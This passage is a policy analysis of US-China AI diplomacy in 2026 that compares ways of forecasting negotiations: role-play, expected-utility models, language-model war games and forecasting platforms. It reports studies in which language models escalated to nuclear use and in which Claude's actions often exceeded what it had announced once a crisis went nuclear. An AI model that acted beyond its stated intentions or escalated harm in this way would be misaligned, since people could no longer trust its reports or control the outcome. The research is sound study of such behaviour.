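By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and a general principle about military AI. They had not agreed on any limit on AI development. Nearly every model would have led an analyst to expect this:

| Model | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No limits without penalties, though harmless steps are possible |
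| Trust game | Steps that build confidence before any limits |
| Chicken | A crisis line while both sides keep racing |
| Fearon's bargaining model | Vague promises while nobody can enforce a stricter deal |
| Two-level game | Deals that need no vote and that each side can describe in its own way |

All five fit the record of 2026, so it gives little reason to prefer one over another. It is a problem for the four-worlds model, in which a clear leader gladly joins a mutual pause but its follower races unless it greatly fears catastrophe. The public positions are closer to the reverse, since Xi has called for human control and Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails. China's statements may be insincere, or it may want restraints that mainly bind the US. Alternatively, Trump may think the risk is far below the 15 percent that the model assigns to both states. In that case, Trump's beliefs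 would be more useful to an analyst than the size of the American lead.

The talks also fit explanations that have little to do with AI risk. Presidents want something to announce after a summit. AI was one of eight outcomes that China listed in September, alongside tariffs, drug enforcement and shipping, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Chen told Ng that negotiators may choose easy subjects first to show results and build trust. Chen was talking about farm goods, but an AI hotline is just as easy to accept.

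These explanations suggest different remedies. If the obstacle is verification, cheaper inspections should bring the governments closer to agreeing on a limit. If it is the Senate, consulting senators early would help more. Neither would achieve much if the leaders don't believe in the danger.

Small steps don't always lead to larger ones. The Geneva talks of 2024 didn't lead to a second round under Biden, although the change of president makes that weak evidence. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and the AI dialogue stops with it, that would suggest AI was mainly an addition to the trade talks. If officials keep meeting and testing the incident channel during a new trade dispute, they probably see a risk worth managing for its own sake.

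## Predicting negotiators with role-play, AI simulations and forecasts

All five models fit the talks of 2026 partly because they predict only broad kinds of outcome, such as a vague promise or a crisis line. A negotiator usually needs to know something more specific, such as whether the other side would accept a particular offer. Researchers have tried four ways of getting such predictions from what they know about the actors:

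| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Descriptions of the parties and their dispute | People act as the parties and negotiate | A decision, and the moves that led to it |
| Expected-utility forecasting | Numbers for each actor's position, influence and interest in the issue | A formula works out who gives way | A point on a scale of possible outcomes |
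| AI simulation | A written scenario with roles | Language models choose the actors' moves | Choices and written reasons, from as many runs as needed |
| Forecasting platforms | A question with rules for settling it | Forecasters give probabilities and revise them | A probability |

### Acting out a dispute

The best evidence for role-play comes from the New Zealand researcher Kesten Green. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) described six real disputes, including labour, commercial and civil ones, and had participants choose the most likely decision in each from a list. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people who relied on their own judgement were right 27 percent of the time, no better than chance.

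*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight disputes. Twenty-three game theorists made 102 forecasts and got 31 percent right. Students using their own judgement did about as well, getting 32 percent of 357 forecasts right. When people acted out the disputes, 62 percent of 105 forecasts matched what the real parties had decided. Forecasters who systematically compared each dispute with similar past ones were right 45 percent of the time.

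*Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary on the 2002 study, argues that its design favoured the game theorists, so the true advantage of role-play may be larger. But the 105 simulations covered only eight disputes, and another eight might have given a quite different rate. A pay dispute also differs greatly from a negotiation between nuclear powers. The participants chose from a list, which would be impossible to write for every deal the US and China might make.

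Role-play seems to work because the players react to each other. Green's *Role Thinking* tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes by collecting 101 forecasts of nine conflicts from 27 naval postgraduate students. The forecasts were little better than guesses. An official who imagines being Xi Jinping without anyone to negotiate against may therefore learn much less than two teams who make each other offers.

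To apply this to an AI agreement, organisers would give each team a private briefing on its outside option, its beliefs about the danger and who must approve a deal at home. If 12 of 20 games ended with a limit on AI development, the organisers couldn't conclude that a real limit was 60 percent likely, because every game used the same briefings. If the US team's briefing overstates how much the president fears losing control of AI, running more games won't correct the error.

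Organisers can deal with this by varying the briefing. If teams agreed on a limit in 12 of 20 games with a worried president but in only 2 of 20 with an unworried one, and analysts thought there was a 25 percent chance that the real president was worried, the combined estimate would be

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 22.5 percent

Analysts would also learn from the difference between the two sets of games that the president's beliefs were worth investigating. If the results had barely changed, they could look into something else.

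### Exercises about AI

In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. Recurring patterns included destabilising races and conflicts between the aims of companies and their governments. Good endings almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete, but that doesn't make cooperation likely. Facilitators' impressions are also a poor basis for numerical forecasts, since the people who attend an AI exercise may worry about AI more than the officials they play.

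In the AI Futures Project's games, much depends on the starting point. One game used a scenario similar to Plan A, with an American government that was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than seemed likely. That government led an international agreement to pause. Because the scenario largely assumed cooperation, players could explore how a pause might work but not whether governments would agree to one. After another game, a participant thought China might have done better by pushing harder for an early deal. That fits the commitment problem, because a follower has less to bargain with as its rival pulls ahead.

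RAND runs a narrower exercise called Day After AGI. Participants play members of a committee of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They face a crisis that also signals more powerful AI to come, discuss options that their staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president. RAND has reported on four runs of one scenario. All the participants play US officials, so the exercise can test whether such officials would think of asking China for help, but not how China would respond.

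### Averaging positions and influence

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed a method that needs no players. Analysts put the possible outcomes on a scale, then ask experts for three numbers about each actor: the outcome it wants, how much influence it could use, and how much it cares about this issue compared with others. They weight each actor by multiplying its influence by how much it cares, and the weighted average of the actors' positions is a first estimate of the outcome.

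Suppose the scale runs from 0 (no limits on AI development) to 100 (a verified pause), and the question is what policy the US will adopt:

| Actor | Position | Influence | Interest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 20 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Congress | 60 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| AI companies | 50 | 25 | 80% | 20 |

The weighted average is

(50 × 20 + 30 × 60 + 20 × 50) / 100 = 38

If an AI incident raised the White House's interest to 100 percent without changing its position, its weight would double and the average would fall to 32. The president's greater attention would therefore produce a worse result for advocates of limits. If the incident also moved the White House's position to 40, the average would rise to about 45.

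The full method also calculates whether each actor expects to gain by pressing another. In a simplified version, the White House considers pressing the companies to move from 50 to 20, and the loser has to adopt the winner's position. Congress backs the companies because its position is closer to theirs. In the original example, this gives each side a weight of 50, so the White House has nothing to gain on average. After the incident, the White House has 100 of the 150 points and therefore a two-thirds chance of winning, so it applies pressure. If the companies give way, the average falls again, from 32 to 28. The program repeats these steps until further bargaining no longer seems worthwhile.

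Supporters of the method usually claim that about 90 percent of its forecasts are right. Much of this claim goes back to Stanley Feder, who worked with a version of the method at the CIA. Feder reported that figure and said the method predicted the exact outcome about twice as often as the analysts who had supplied the data. Bueno de Mesquita also published a 1984 forecast, made five years before Ayatollah Khomeini died, that correctly named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as Iran's future leaders.

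The overall record is hard for outsiders to check because many of the forecasts were made for governments and private clients. A figure of 90 percent also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The extra calculations may add less than they seem to. *The European Union Decides* (2006), a large study of EU legislation, found that simple compromise models, which average the positions much as above, predicted outcomes at least as well as more complicated bargaining models. Most of the value may therefore come from having experts write down who wants what.

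The average has a more basic weakness for international agreements because it always predicts a compromise. If the White House would veto anything above 30, a forecast of 38 describes a policy that can't happen. The method suits questions where everyone expects some decision, such as how strict a testing rule will be. An analyst who uses it for a treaty should first check that a bargaining range exists.

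### Language models in two-player games

Language models can play a government hundreds of times for very little money. The largest relevant test is *GT-HARMBENCH*, in which Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios and had each model play against a copy of itself. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and graded them for realism and for how well they fitted one of six standard games. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to accept a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment.

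Overall, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together in 61 percent of cases. The differences between models were enormous:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

An analyst who had Claude Opus 4.5 play both governments in a prisoner's dilemma would predict that they nearly always cooperate, while one who used DeepSeek V3.2 would predict a race. Claude and GPT-5.2 also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the trust game, whereas a government that cared only about its payoffs would do the opposite.

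The wording mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories made the models choose the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When the prisoner's dilemma was presented only as payoffs, without a story, the models defected about 91 percent of the time. Shuffling the order of the options also cut the models' success rate from 85 percent to about 75 percent in a simple game where both sides only had to pick the same option.

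The researchers also tested six of the models with added text describing five arrangements that might help the players cooperate. A trusted mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of good choices by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62 percent. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points. In the game of chicken, contracts and messages backfired because a model often pressed on when they indicated that its opponent would give way. The share of games in which both models pressed on rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with messages.

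This is weak evidence about governments, since the models were only given text saying that a mediator or a contract existed. But the theory does predict the backfiring in the game of chicken. The result also suggests checking whether any real crisis procedure requires one side to announce that it will stop before the other has committed itself.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

A single choice between two options leaves out most of what happens in a negotiation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides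 moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated moves that were already extreme.

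GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons every time in these games and won 75 percent of them, whereas in open-ended games it used the weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. Its earlier restraint led opponents to underestimate the danger near the end. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Agreements with an expiry date also have a deadline, so negotiators could still use such games to look for dangerous moves shortly before an agreement expires.

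At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but once the crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had announced. A government could similarly answer every message on an incident channel and still break a promise to pause, so a good record on small promises may be weak evidence that it will keep large ones.

In roughly 650 decisions, the models never chose the eight of the 30 options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most accommodating thing they did was return to the starting position, which they chose 6.9 percent of the time. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba. A simulation in which nobody concedes will predict that almost every negotiation fails.

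Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the game may also contribute, because every game produced a winner, which leaves little room for a deal that benefits both sides. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation but also arms control and non-proliferation, which are closer to the bargaining over AI.

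### Leaders, or texts about leaders?

Payne reports that the models' behaviour supports several ideas from classic writers on strategy, such as Thomas Schelling's on commitment and Herman Kahn's on escalation. But the models were probably trained on those writers' work, along with many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, so behaviour that fits Schelling's theory may show only that his work is in the training data.

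Comparisons with people are more informative. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and didn't adjust properly to different kinds of opponent. *Human vs. Machine* also cites earlier military war games in which replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but led to more use of nuclear weapons.

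A model playing a particular leader, such as Xi, will tend to repeat his public position on AI, because most of the writing about his views comes from speeches, official reports and foreign commentary. But a negotiator needs to know whether he believes that position. Companies also adjust their models after training to suit users' preferences, which can make a simulated leader more agreeable than the real one. The spread from 8 to 98 percent in the prisoner's dilemma suggests that a company's training choices could matter more than the description of the country.

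New negotiations would test the models better than past crises, whose outcomes may be in the training data. Before a summit, researchers could run several models on several wordings of the scenario and publish the predictions. If the predictions change when researchers swap two options or remove the country names, they should report the whole range and not just an average. After a few dozen negotiations, they could compare the models' accuracy with that of human role-players.

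AI models are already useful for suggesting moves. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI each acted as the US National Security Council during a simulated conflict over Taiwan. The AI was unreliable and sometimes failed to respond fully, but it proposed options that the humans had missed, including a vigorous campaign against Chinese propaganda. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas and often adopted them.

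*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. People play open-ended war games alongside or against characters controlled by language models. This could preserve the back-and-forth that made role-play accurate in Green's experiments, but nobody has yet shown that role-play with artificial opponents is as accurate.

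### What counts as an agreement?

Forecasting platforms ask people for a probability directly. Forecasters can use any of the other methods, read the news and revise their estimates, and the platform records their accuracy. In early June 2026, Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, showed a 9 percent chance for the question "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?"

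Other questions have very different forecasts because they count different things. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In October 2024 the forecast was 20 percent for 2030 and 30 percent for 2035. By August 2025 the figures had fallen to 16 and 25 percent, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed 35 percent for a treaty that the two countries had merely signed before 2030, and 58 percent for one signed before 2035.

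A country that signs a treaty usually becomes a party only after ratifying it. The US signed the nuclear test ban but the Senate rejected it, so that treaty would count under the "signed" wording but not the "party" one. If the same people had made both forecasts in late 2024, the forecasts would have implied that a signed AI treaty had about a 57 percent chance (20 divided by 35) of also meeting the "party" wording by 2030. The two groups of forecasters may have differed, so this figure is only a rough guide.

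Good Judgment Open (2025) used a much looser definition in a May 2025 question about a trade agreement between the US and China, counting even a joint statement if both governments publicly acknowledged it. The question closed within two weeks. By that standard, the two countries already have an AI agreement, because both announced the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026. The November understanding on military AI wouldn't count, because only the US has described it.

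| What has to happen | Probability | Date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments acknowledge an agreement or joint statement on AI | Already happened | – |
| They sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development before 2030 | 35% | December 2024 |
| They are parties to such a treaty in 2030 | 16% | August 2025 |
| They agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 |

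The dates explain some of the differences, since the 9 percent figure predates the autumn's talks. But someone who says that an AI agreement is unlikely and someone who says that one already exists may agree on every fact and differ only in what they count as an agreement. The word "monitors" in the treaty questions matters as well as "signed", because a treaty that let inspectors count chips without restricting their use could satisfy those questions without limiting development.

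The accuracy of such forecasts is hard to judge. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that the share of questions a forecaster gets right depends on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions. A single outcome is also weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If one forecaster gives a limit before 2029 a 9 percent chance, another gives it 25 percent, and no limit follows, then the first gave the actual outcome 91 percent and the second gave it 75 percent. That favours the first by only 1.2 to 1. Researchers need many questions about smaller steps to find out who understands these negotiations.

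Surveys of experts can also produce probabilities, but they usually record one answer from each person and don't score it later. In Green's results, experts who used no formal method were right only about a third of the time, which is a reason for caution. A survey would be more useful if diplomats and AI researchers answered the same precisely worded question, then answered it again after each round of talks.

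Forecasters can also help governments choose between proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a partnership in which Metaculus's professional forecasters estimate the chance that confidence-building measures between the US and China would succeed. A government could use such estimates to drop measures that are unlikely to succeed before negotiating them for months. However, the measure with the highest chance of success may not be the best one, because the easiest to agree on may achieve the least. If a hotline had an 80 percent chance of success and would reduce some danger by 2 percent, while an inspection deal had a 10 percent chance and would reduce it by 40 percent, the inspection deal would reduce the danger more on average (4 percent against 1.6).

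### Choosing a method

The methods work better together because each is good at a different job. Suppose American officials want to know whether the incident channel would survive a crisis over Taiwan. They could start by having several language models, with differently worded instructions, list ways the channel might fail. Most of the suggestions might be useless, but one overlooked possibility, such as a Chinese duty officer who needs a minister's permission to reply, would justify the small expense.

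People who have worked in the relevant ministries could then act out the most plausible failures, once under the existing rules and once under a rule that exempts technical staff from political retaliation. Role-play is the best of the four for this because it can show how each side responds to the other's reactions. If the exemption makes no difference in any of the games, officials should look for another remedy before asking China for this one.

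The weighted average could help with a narrower question, such as how much technical detail American agencies would allow the channel to carry. Nobody doubts that there will be some rule on this, and officials could collect the agencies' positions in a few days.

Forecasters should come last, when the proposal is specific enough for a clear question. "Will each side answer a test message within 24 hours in every month of 2027?" would avoid the argument about the answer that "Will the channel survive?" would invite. Officials could ask for separate probabilities with and without the exemption. The difference may not be the exemption's effect, because governments that accept an exemption may already be on better terms.
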